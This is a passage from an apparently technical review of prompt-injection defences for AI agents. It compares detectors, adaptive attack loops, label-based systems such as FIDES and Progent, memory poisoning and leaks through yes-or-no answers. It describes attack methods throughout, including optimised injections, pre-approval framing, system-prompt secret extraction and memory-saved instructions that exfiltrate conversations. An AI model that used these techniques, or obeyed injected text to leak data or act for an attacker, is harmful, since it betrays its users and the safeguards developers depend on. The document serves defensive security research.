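Its results also depend on the page format. It caught about 94% of attacks in Markdown and flagged 7.4% of clean pages. With a stricter threshold, it flagged about 1% of clean pages in every text format. It still caught 97% of attacks in HTML, but only 83% to 84% in Markdown and the accessibility tree.

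Even these figures may be too favourable. The collection includes an attack from the live web only if a classifier or a list of phrases flagged it and language models then identified it as an attack. The test therefore omits injections that escaped these checks, which would be the hardest to detect.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Half the pages in BrowseSafe++ contain an attack, but in normal use attacks are much rarer. Let π be the share of documents that are malicious, d the share of attacks that a detector catches, and f its false positive rate. The share of its alarms that are correct is

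πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose that 1 document in 10,000 is malicious, and that a detector catches 99% of malicious documents and flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million documents, it would catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

If 1 document in 100 were malicious, the same detector would raise only one false alarm for each true one. A detector may therefore work well on an inbox that attackers target heavily but be a nuisance on one they ignore. At the hypothetical rate of 1 in 10,000, BrowseSafe-Guard's main results imply about 140 false alarms per true one for HTML pages and almost 800 for Markdown.

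Nobody knows the true rate for most agents. Chen and colleagues collected 1.09 million suspicious pages, of which only 5.3% contained an injection, which gives some idea of the problem. The pages came from both a classifier and a phrase search, so this figure isn't the precision of any single detector.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. A sanitiser may delete a harmless sentence that the task didn't need, but blocking the whole page is more disruptive. When Chen and colleagues put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent and replaced flagged pages with a notice, the agent's completion rate on tasks without attacks fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. The chance of a false alarm during a task also grows with the number of pages the agent reads. If each page independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, an agent that reads twenty pages has an 18% chance of at least one.

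### The practical case for detection

Detectors are popular partly because a developer can put one in front of an existing agent in an afternoon, without redesigning the planner or deciding who may read each document. They also work with tools that return no labels, which is most tools in 2026. An agent behind a detector can read a stranger's email and then answer it or pay a bill. When false alarms are rare, the detector causes few tasks to fail.

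Detectors can also catch some manipulation that breaks no rule about data flow, such as the attack that made Costa and colleagues' agent recommend a particular place to the user. BrowseSafe++ contains similar attacks, including 2,191 "preference overrides" and 65 attempts to poison rankings or reviews. A detector can flag a page containing such an attack before the agent reads it, but only if the text looks like an attack. A fake review that simply praises a bad hotel contains no instruction for the detector to find.

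Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tested by adapting their attacks to each one, but they still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Most of the injections that Google found on the open web were unsophisticated.

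## How detectors hold up against adaptive attackers

Most published scores for detectors come from fixed sets of attacks. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they measure only how a detector handles attacks written without that detector in mind. A real attacker whose message gets blocked can reword it and try again. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, therefore argue that defences should be tested against the strongest attack available, from someone who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power.

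Developers often make the problem worse by training a detector on the same kinds of attack that they later test it with. This does limited harm in most uses of machine learning, where new inputs resemble old ones, but attackers look for inputs that don't. The same weakness appeared earlier in image recognition, where in 2017 David Wagner and Nicholas Carlini, one of Nasr's co-authors, got past ten methods for detecting manipulated images. Zhan and others (2025) reported in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* that eight defences for agents failed against attacks optimised for them.

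### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a loop with four steps:

1. Propose some candidate texts.
2. Score each one by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the method that produces candidates, and start again.

A good score for guiding an attacker's search is hard to design. If the score records only whether an attempt worked, the search is close to guessing, because almost all early attempts fail. A graded score shows which failures came close, but the search may find texts that score well without achieving the attacker's goal. Nasr and colleagues saw this happen, and checked all their successful attacks by hand.

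They used four versions of the loop:

- Gradient attacks use the model's internal parameters to calculate which changes to the text would help. They need full access to the model, and Nasr and colleagues consider them unreliable for language models.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for high scores. The model had five tries in each session and 32 sessions for each case.
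- Search attacks have a language model rewrite earlier candidates, while a program keeps the best ones of several different kinds. Each search could query the defended agent up to 800 times.
- Human attackers took part in an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but didn't know which defence it had, if any.

### Twelve defences

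Nasr and colleagues published tests of 12 defences in October 2025. Ten address prompt injection and the other two address only jailbreaks. The researchers picked the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence and usually kept the benchmark its developers had used, so the results don't rank the defences against each other.

Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack against eight of the defences on the same part of AgentDojo, so these can be compared more directly. The table shows seven of them and an agent with no defence. Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google. Spotlighting marks off parts of the prompt with special symbols, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

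| Defence | User tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds, GPT-5 Mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
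| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best of the detectors on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. PromptGuard had little effect on either the agent's work or the attacker's success. On GPT-5 Mini, the attack success rate was higher with Protect AI's detector than with no defence, partly because the researchers left out some attack goals when testing this detector.

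The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the undefended model. A developer who tested a useless detector on this model with the fixed attack alone would have measured a perfect score. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise the rates for GPT-5 Mini further, but they did not test this.

The detectors did slow the search. The median successful search needed 13 queries against the undefended Gemini agent, 46 against PIGuard, and 20 to 30 against the other detectors. The extra queries are a small obstacle for an attacker who can automate them.

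Many of the successful attack texts looked like ordinary workplace notes and contained nothing obviously harmful. A classifier given only the text cannot reliably distinguish them from real notes.

MELON compares the agent's tool calls with those from a second run without the user's request, so it doesn't depend on how the injected text looks. The attacker's search for a working injection still succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama 3.3 70B without any knowledge of the defence, because some texts happened to trigger the attacker's tool call only in the normal run. When the researchers gave the attacking model full details of MELON, it quickly learned to exploit the difference between the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

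The researchers attacked DataSentinel using reinforcement learning. The attacker had to make the main model do a different task, such as spam detection instead of sentiment analysis, without stopping the test model from repeating its secret key. The main model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without a defence, and the detector missed every attack. The attacker had failed almost completely early in training and improved suddenly after finding a few texts that partly worked, so a shorter test would have made DataSentinel look robust.

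Defences that rely on the agent's own model did no better. Nasr and colleagues found that fixed attacks against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 1% figure is for Spotlighting combined with MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that Meta trained to ignore injections. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign alone rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in every case against StruQ, an earlier defence of this type.

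### What the attackers could see

After each attempt on a detector, the search attack received the detector's verdict and confidence score, which someone attacking a company's agent from outside wouldn't normally see. This advantage is less unrealistic for Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, which anyone can download and practise on privately, than for Model Armor, which is proprietary.

The human participants had no such scores, yet they produced hundreds of successful attacks on the detectors and 69 on MELON. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both groups of tests covered, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try a scenario that the search tried only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the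 search.

None of the 12 defences uses labels. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar designs because the agent makes its plan before it reads the attacker's text, so the attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that these designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Five of the team had also helped to create CaMeL. Their reason is sound, but the study provides no evidence of how well label-based defences withstand attacks designed for them. Testing this would have required tasks in which outside data legitimately affects what the agent does next.

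### PromptArmor's own adaptive test

PromptArmor, the sanitiser that uses a general-purpose language model to find and delete injections, was not among the 12 either. Shi and colleagues ran their own adaptive test of PromptArmor and concluded that it withstands strong attacks. They used AgentVigil, a program that generates attack templates and improves them based on how often they succeed. They ran it once against undefended agents and once against agents with PromptArmor, and kept the five best templates from each run.

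| | Templates developed against undefended agents | Templates developed against PromptArmor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks succeed without a defence | 70.5% | 37.0% |
| Attacks succeed with PromptArmor | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| PromptArmor misses the injection | 4.9% | 2.3% |

Attack success rates with PromptArmor are very low, but the other figures suggest that the attack did not really adapt to it. Compared with templates developed without PromptArmor, those developed against it were only about half as effective at hijacking an undefended agent, and PromptArmor detected them more often. PromptArmor may be very hard to fool, or the search may have been too weak to find a way.

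The second explanation is at least as likely. Shi and colleagues don't report how many attempts AgentVigil made, and its templates have to work across many tasks, whereas Nasr and colleagues searched for a new text in each scenario. The model inside PromptArmor also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can search for wording that gets past it and still hijacks the agent. PromptArmor's robustness is unproven until someone tries this with many attempts.

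PromptArmor can fail even against fixed attacks if it runs on a small model. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) tested it with Qwen3-8B on three benchmarks, and it flagged only 21% to 32% of the attacks. With the same model, Shi and colleagues caught 73% of the attacks in AgentDojo, or 84% when the model reasoned before answering. In Shah and colleagues' test, the model also paraphrased the injections instead of copying them, so PromptArmor could delete the injected text in fewer than 1% of the cases it flagged.

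### A filter on the output

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared filters on a model's input with a filter on its output in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. The attacker in their tests is the user of a chatbot, not a stranger who plants text for an agent to read. The user tries to extract three secrets, such as a login token, from the developer's instructions to the chatbot.

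The attacker is a language model. It sends ten messages per round, then uses the replies to refine the messages that came closest to a leak, and also tries new approaches. A reply scores 0.30 for each secret it contains, 0.10 for the chatbot's name and 0.05 for each longer passage copied from the chatbot's instructions. Deep and colleagues ran each defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro until a reply scored at least 0.9 or the attacker had used 500 rounds. The ninth configuration, which had no defence, leaked everything within 25 rounds.

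| Defence | Round in which a reply scored at least 0.9 |
| --- | --- |
| Input filter with search patterns and a language model | 39 |
| Instructions never to reveal secrets | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| Output filter | none |
| All of these combined | none |
| All of these except the output filter | none; highest score 0.10 |

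The defences that broke did so suddenly, after many rounds with leak scores close to zero. Placing the security rules before and after the user's text looked safe for the first 25 rounds, when the worst leak score was 0.05, but after 277 rounds the worst score was 0.95. Deep and colleagues conclude that a test of fewer than 50 to 100 rounds can seriously overestimate how well a defence works.

The output filter is ordinary code that checks each reply before the user sees it and blocks any that contains part of the developer's instructions. It only has to recognise secrets that the developer can list, whereas an input filter has to recognise the unlimited ways of asking for them.

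Deep and colleagues tested the output filter, alone and combined with the other defences, in three more runs of 5,000 attacks each. (They give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.) They found no leaks, but the test could hardly have detected any, because the scoring looks for exact copies, which the filter already blocks. If the model had encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, the reply would have passed the filter and scored zero. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap in both the filter and the scoring. Their result shows that the filter reliably blocks exact copies, but secrets may still have leaked in other forms.

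The last row of the table shows that, without the output filter, the combined defences leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but no leak scored more than 0.10. A single secret scores 0.30, so the attacker never obtained a readable one. This does not fit well with the paper's claim that only output filtering held. Several weak defences together protected the secrets through 500 rounds, though Deep and colleagues report only one such run.

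### Agents and models in 2026

Most of the models that Nasr and colleagues attacked are now more than a year old. The best evidence on newer ones comes from BrowseSafe-Adapt, the adaptive attack that Chen and colleagues published with BrowseSafe++ in October 2026. They tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks, starting each time with an injection from the benchmark. If the injection failed, one language model examined the agent's run to find out why and another rewrote the injection. The attacker had up to 64 attempts at each task. Chen and colleagues judged success with a fixed check written before the attack began.

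| Agent's model | Original injection succeeds | Adapted injection succeeds | Adapted, changing the agent's answer | Adapted, changing data or taking an action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
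| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

These rates are shares of tasks, not attempts, and they measure the models' own resistance without a detector. The results for fixed injections don't show how much the models differ. Kimi K2 and GPT-5.5 look about equally safe in the first column, but adapted attacks that required an action succeeded three times as often against Kimi K2.

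Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 resist prompt injections meant to trigger actions much better than those meant to change their answers. This is encouraging, since most people would rather get a bad answer than lose their files. But checking tool calls does little to prevent manipulated answers.

Chen and colleagues gave their attacker considerable help. They reset the test environment before every attempt, so a failed attack left no trace, and let the attacker's models inspect the agent's run. An attacker targeting a commercial browser agent could approximate these conditions by subscribing to the product and practising on a private web page. However, the adaptive test did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may resist better.

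Deep and colleagues also tested three models without any added defence and found large differences between them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked all three secrets within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its highest score. Each model attacked a copy of itself, so part of the difference could come from Claude's performance as an attacker.

Training a model against injections helps, but much less than results on fixed attacks suggest. Shah and colleagues trained five open reasoning models so that their internal activity just before answering would be the same whether or not the text contained an injection. They then trained a small attacking model against each defended model. An attack only had to make the defended model begin its answer with a certain word, and the attacker had eight tries per example.

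After the training, fixed attacks on this benchmark succeeded 0.7% of the time against Qwen3-8B, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 59% of the examples. The adaptive attacker's success rate was lowest for GPT-OSS-20B, at 37%, while Gemma-4-E4B had almost no protection. On GPT-OSS-20B, Shah and colleagues also compared their method with one that trains the model's written output instead. The alternative did better against fixed attacks but worse against the adaptive attacker, so testing only with fixed attacks would have favoured the weaker defence.

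### Repeated attempts

In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, participants who attacked an agent that used MELON and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded with 0.3% of their submissions. If each submission independently had that chance of success, 500 submissions would have a 78% chance of producing at least one success.

For a detector that lets 1% of attacks through, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

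1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

An attacker can send 100 emails at almost no cost, either to one inbox or to 100 different companies. If the emails go to different companies, each company faces a 1% risk, but the attacker still has a 63% chance of getting into at least one.

Real attempts are rarely independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. If an agent is always vulnerable in 1% of situations and never in the others, repeating the same attack in one situation adds nothing. But an attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula for independent attempts predicts. Both effects appear in BrowseSafe-Adapt. For GPT-5.5, 64 independent attempts at the original success rate of 0.49% would have a 27% chance of at least one success, but the adaptive attack reached 65%. For Claude Sonnet 5, the original rate of 2.05% would give a 73% chance, but the attack reached only 31%,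 probably because a few tasks were easy to attack and many were very hard.

A defender can also limit the number of attempts. If a detector catches 99 of 100 messages from the same sender, the mail system can block the sender long before the hundredth. This works less well if the attacker uses a new address for each message, or practises on a private copy of the detector and sends only text that the copy failed to catch.

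## How attackers get around labels, and what detectors add

None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke uses labels. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that systems such as FIDES and CaMeL are roughly where detectors were before attackers adapted to them, because most of their near-zero attack success rates were measured on fixed sets of attacks. In June 2026 they tried an adaptive attack on one defence of this kind, Progent.

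### An adaptive attack on Progent

Progent compares the name and arguments of every tool call with a list of rules. Ordinary code makes the comparison, but a language model writes the rules from the user's request and revises them as tool results arrive. Progent shares the central idea of label systems, a check that a hijacked agent cannot override, but it isn't a label system because it doesn't record where an argument came from.

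The model that revises the rules is the obvious target. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an injection that presents the attacker's action as a routine step with prior approval, to get this model to add the action to the list. They wrote it by hand, without using a search to improve it. They ran the test three times on eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo environments. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was both the agent and the model that revised the rules.

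| | No defence, stock attack | Progent, stock attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks succeed, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attacks succeed, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attacks succeed, office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks succeed, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

On average, the adaptive attack did worse than the stock one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording, meant to persuade the rule writer, also made the agent less likely to obey. The success rate roughly doubled in banking, which they attribute to chance. But the rise of 1.8 points is larger than the standard deviation of either figure, so the attack may have worked slightly there. The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent, because the agent ignored those injections even without a defence.

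Progent's developers earlier reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks, using GPT-4o. The new result agrees with theirs, but one handwritten attack on a weak model is a much milder test than the hundreds of automated attempts that broke the detectors. The four researchers behind the new result work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools based on this type of defence, and they describe their results as preliminary.

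*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that adapts its attacks to the target, covers Progent, CaMeL and a third system, DRIFT. Progent and DRIFT rely on a second language model during the run. The benchmark optimised its attacks against one such model but used another in the final test, so its success rates for these two systems are lower bounds.

Attackers may not need to defeat the check if they can reach their goal with calls the policy allows. Narisetty and colleagues did not test such attacks but list them as their next experiment.

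### Sources that deserve less trust than their labels

GitHub's MCP server labels issues in private repositories as trusted. Suppose a support engineer pastes a customer's email into one of these issues, and the email contains planted instructions. When an agent reads the issue, its conversation is labelled (trusted, private), so the trusted action rule permits every consequential call. Microsoft's policy for public posts doesn't stop the agent either, because it blocks a post only if the conversation is both untrusted and private. The agent can therefore publish private code, as in the Pacman attack, without breaking either rule.

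Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed adequately specifies how to assign the first labels. For example, all of them treat the user's request as trusted, even though users paste in text from elsewhere. Better authentication solves only part of the problem. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, a signature shows where a document came from, but not that its contents are safe or correct.

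Tools can also change after a user has approved them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes COBRA, a defence that stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved tool definition and detects later changes. On one benchmark of attacks through MCP, COBRA blocked all nine that were within its scope. But it can't control what a compromised server does internally after receiving a legitimate call.

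A detector can help with wrongly trusted sources because it can scan text regardless of its label. If it misses the instructions in the customer's email, the agent is no worse off than without a detector. But if a clean scan can upgrade a document to "trusted", each missed attack produces another wrongly trusted document.

### False content in permitted calls

An attacker can also falsify the data an agent uses without changing its plan. *SPA* gives the example of a bank transfer in which the agent takes every step the user intended but sends the money to an account the attacker chose. The document that supplies the account number need not contain any instructions. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes such attacks as harder to stop than those that need an extra tool, because removing the agent's tools doesn't help if the attack uses the same ones as the task.

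Labels can stop a bank transfer if the policy requires the account number to come from a trusted source, but they offer less protection for a summary. If a poisoned report leads the agent to tell its user that a failing supplier is financially sound, no tool call breaks a rule. The software can mark the summary as untrusted, but the user still has to decide whether to believe it.

Foerster and colleagues call it "branch steering" when an attacker deceives their screen-operating agent about what is on the screen, so that its program takes an existing branch that suits the attacker. They tried two checks:

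- The first compared the model's description with the web page's underlying code. It stopped a deceptive advertisement in one banner format but failed in another, where the attacker could also change what the code appeared to show.
- The second asked other models to confirm the first model's answer. Small changes to an advertisement's pixels still got past it, even at a setting so strict that it raised many false alarms. It also raised the agent's token use to 6.57 times that of an undefended agent.

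Restricting which destinations an agent can contact can stop some of the same attacks, but these tests did not include such a rule. In one of its tests, COBRA limited web requests to domains approved in the plan, so a deceptive button could not send the agent to an unapproved site. Two attacks remained, and both depended on the meaning of text that the agent was allowed to send.

Detectors are also weak here, because a false account number looks like any other. A program can catch it only by comparing it with something independent, such as the supplier's previous invoices. If the comparison misses a false number, this does not weaken the label guarantee, which never covered whether the data was true.

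### Small answers that add up

FIDES allows exceptions for yes-or-no answers because each reveals at most one bit, but 20 answers can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases. For example, if an outsider is allowed to ask an agent whether an employee's salary exceeds a given amount, each well-chosen question halves the remaining range, so 20 questions are enough to find any whole-dollar salary below $1,048,576.

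The sender of an untrusted email can use the same capacity to steer an agent. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to select any four-letter string, since there are 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. The harm depends on how many different outcomes the agent's plan allows.

An assistant can reveal private information without stating it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack in which an outsider shares a list of true and invented facts about a person and asks the person's assistant to correct it. The assistant writes nothing private, but it in effect confirms each entry it keeps. The attack leaked 75.6% of the private items from an assistant that relied on detailed privacy instructions in its prompt. Refusals can also leak information. *Causality Laundering* (2026) notes that an agent denied permission to read a file can infer that the file exists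 and pass this on.

Code can limit the total disclosed by counting answers. If the policy in the salary example allowed five answers, the outsider could narrow the salary no further than a range of 32,768 dollars. The count has to cover every question about the same secret, including those asked in other sessions or by accomplices.

A detector that checks one answer at a time will not flag "yes". One that checks the whole exchange might detect the narrowing questions, and if it missed them, the limit would still apply. Shim and colleagues describe a related attack that splits one fact across several harmless-looking messages, but they did not test it.

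### Influence that survives the session

According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES discards its labels when the planner finishes a run. If the agent saved something to memory during the run, a later session may read it without a label showing its origin. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which an untrusted document or website caused ChatGPT's Mac app to save malicious instructions as a memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in requests for invisible images.

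Many agents have a model condense text into short notes, and save the notes instead of the original. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that this step can remove both the malicious wording and the record of the source, while keeping the part that triggers an action. For example, an instruction on a web page to send all reports to a certain address might become the note "Reports go to this address", which looks like something the user said.

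*MemLineage* attaches the label to the memory entry, so the label survives condensing and the end of the session. Nobody has to recognise the attack for this to work.

A detector is most likely to catch an attack when the original text arrives, because a note condensed from that text may contain nothing suspicious. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) adds that poisoned memories can go unnoticed for a long time before they affect the agent's behaviour. If the detector misses the attack, the restriction still applies as long as the note keeps its untrusted label, but without the label that one miss can affect every later session.

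### NeuroTaint and estimated labels

The join treats everything an agent writes after reading one untrusted email as untrusted, including text that the email did not influence. *Ghost in the Agent*, published in April 2026, presents a system called NeuroTaint that tries to identify the actual influences. It examines the log of a finished run and looks for signs of each untrusted source in the arguments of each sensitive call:

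1. It searches for a unique marker that it added to the source when the agent read it.
2. It measures how much wording the source and the argument share.
3. It compares their meaning, using vectors of numbers that represent the texts.
4. It repeats the comparison with separate passages of the source, in case a short injection is buried in a long page.

If all of these fail, a language model estimates whether the agent would have made the call without that source. NeuroTaint also saves its records between sessions, so it can connect a call to something the agent read days earlier.

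The test set, TaintBench, has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content reaches or influences a sensitive call. The table compares NeuroTaint with a baseline based on FIDES.

| | Real flows found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 |
| FIDES baseline | 108 | 106 |

*Ghost in the Agent* concludes that NeuroTaint tracks flows much better than FIDES, which is correct as a comparison of detectors. NeuroTaint scores 0.93 and the baseline 0.52 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that reflects both false alarms and missed flows. But a program that flagged all 400 scenarios would score 0.67. FIDES restricts calls that might depend on untrusted data without checking whether they do, so in this kind of test its unnecessary restrictions count as errors.

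The baseline's missed flows are harder to explain. *Ghost in the Agent* lists as a flow that FIDES misses an example in which a poisoned search result makes an agent send its research to an outside address. Under Costa and colleagues' rules, however, the search result would make the conversation untrusted, and the trusted action rule would block the call. The baseline also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. This suggests that it did not recognise their tools. Its misses across sessions are more convincing, since FIDES does discard its labels between sessions. On InjecAgent and ToolEmu, two older benchmarks that score unsafe actions, the two systems performed almost identically.

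NeuroTaint works after the run, so it can help someone investigate a leak but can't prevent one. Using its estimates as labels during the run would cause far fewer needless blocks, but 13 of the 200 real flows in TaintBench would have no untrusted label, and the policy check would approve those calls. In ten of the 13, rewording or a delay had weakened the resemblance to the source, and an attacker could try to produce the same effect.

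Joining the labels of all inputs keeps untrusted text untrusted however the model rewords it. If a system estimates labels instead, its security depends on how well the estimator recognises reworded text, and adaptive attackers have repeatedly exploited this kind of weakness in detectors.

Estimates are safer as a guide for reviewers. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged. It dismissed all 16 false alarms, but it also dismissed about eight of the 187 real flows.

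### A model that approves releases

FlowSeal, which Shim and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a model's judgement at a different point. The owner registers private records along with the people who may receive them. Ordinary code intercepts every message or edit the agent tries to send. It allows those going to recipients the owner trusts and stops those going to recipients on a blocklist. For anyone else, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the protected records and classifies it as "safe" or "blocked". This model does not see the agent's conversation, so an outsider cannot argue with it directly.

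Shim and colleagues prove that information derived from a protected record can reach an unapproved recipient only if the checking model wrongly answers "safe". The code therefore guarantees that the check happens, but not that its answer is right. To measure how much depends on that answer, they replaced the model with a fixed response. In their test attack, an outsider asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document.

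| Checker | Private items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The model makes the system usable, but almost all the protection against unknown recipients depends on it. In the second row, the checker never answers "safe", so the theorem implies that nothing should leak, yet the test recorded leaks of 1.3%. Either the model that scored the leaks made mistakes or some information escaped by a route the theorem doesn't cover.

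FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of private items across all the attacks that Shim and colleagues tried. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the list-correction attack leaked nothing, compared with 34.7% under another model-based defence. This is a large improvement on asking the agent to protect privacy by itself. But Shim and colleagues did not optimise the attacks against the checker, and their study did not cover prompt injection. The checker reads the agent's text, which an attacker may be able to influence. In the study, the checker most often failed by missing a paraphrase, so an attacker would probably try paraphrasing first.

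They also wrongly claim that FIDES leaves all enforcement to the language model. Ordinary code applies FIDES's rules, as Narisetty and colleagues recognise. When the recipient is unknown, FlowSeal relies on a model's judgement, whereas the permitted flow rule would block the action.

### Using both

Whether a detector can weaken labels depends on how the developer combines them. Let P be the set of tool calls that the label policy allows, and D the set that the detector allows. If a call needs both approvals, the agent can make only the calls in

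P ∩ D,

all of which are also in P. Even if the detector fails completely, the agent can do nothing that the policy forbids. If either approval is enough, the agent can make any call in

P ∪ D,

and an attacker only has to fool the detector. FlowSeal has this second structure, since its code releases a text if the labels permit it or the model calls it safe. An agent that trusts every document that passes a scan has the same weakness.

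If both approvals are required, the detector may catch attacks that the labels would not stop, such as the instructions in the customer's pasted email or an injection that tries to distort a summary. When the detector misses something, the labels still limit where private data can go.

The size of the benefit from combining labels with a detector is uncertain. Suppose the policy permits 10% of attackers' goals and the detector misses 5% of attacks. If the two were independent, 0.5% of attacks would succeed. But an attack that stays within the policy, such as one that supplies a false account number, often contains little that looks malicious, so the detector will probably miss more than 5% of these. At worst, the policy permits every attack the detector misses, and 5% succeed, the same as with the detector alone.

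*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports combining models with fixed rules, as long as independent code still authorises protected actions. One of its examples is Claude Code, a coding agent that combines a model's assessment of each action with permission rules and an optional sandbox. The paper also warns that attackers can get past both a model and the detector guarding it by optimising an attack against each.

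Relying on a detector alone is hardest to justify when the attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 working as a coding agent, where adaptive injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. These figures measure the model's own resistance, but detectors have the same problem, since each new wording is another chance of a mistake. Rewording an injection doesn't change the result of a rule that forbids sending private data to a stranger.

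Developers can also be tempted to relax the policy when a detector has good test scores, for example by letting the agent treat scanned mail as trusted. This turns the first arrangement into the second, often without anyone deciding to give up the guarantee. A safer use is to scan both what the agent reads and its answers to the user, because label policies usually allow those answers whatever they contain.

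## What restriction costs in completed tasks

Developers are tempted to relax label policies because strict ones stop agents from finishing ordinary work. Researchers measure this loss by comparing how many tasks an agent completes with and without a defence when no attacker is present. In tests so far, the loss has ranged from none to all of the tasks the agent could complete without the defence.

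### Label creep

In label creep, restrictive labels build up during a task until the policy allows few actions. This can happen without an attacker. Suppose Alex gives an agent several errands, and the agent reads every tool result itself. The policy lets the agent send an email if the recipient may read everything in the conversation (permitted flow), and book a meeting room if the conversation is trusted (trusted action).

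| Tool call | Label of the conversation afterwards | Email Priya | Email Marco | Book a room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | (trusted, everyone) | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Read the team's notes | (trusted, {Alex, Priya, Marco}) | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Read Priya's sales figures | (trusted, {Alex, Priya}) | allowed | blocked | allowed |
| Read Marco's email to Alex | (trusted, {Alex}) | blocked | blocked | allowed |
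| Read a supplier's email to Alex | (untrusted, {Alex}) | blocked | blocked | blocked |

After four harmless reads, the agent can do little except report to Alex, and further reading can't lift the restriction. The software blocks it from booking the room because it cannot rule out that the supplier's email influenced the booking, even though the room has nothing to do with the supplier. An agent that kept the supplier's email in a variable, as FIDES does, could still book the room.

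### FIDES on AgentDojo

The most detailed measurements of this loss come from the 2025 evaluation of FIDES by Costa and colleagues. They tested GPT-4o and o1, which newer models have long since surpassed, on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with and without attacks, and averaged the results over five runs.

The attack was a fixed template that named the tools the attacker wanted the agent to call. The trust labels came from the benchmark's injection points, so the test measures only how well the software enforces correct labels.

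| Planner (GPT-4o) | Successful injections without policy checks | Successful injections with policy checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic planner, which reads everything | 152 | 0 |
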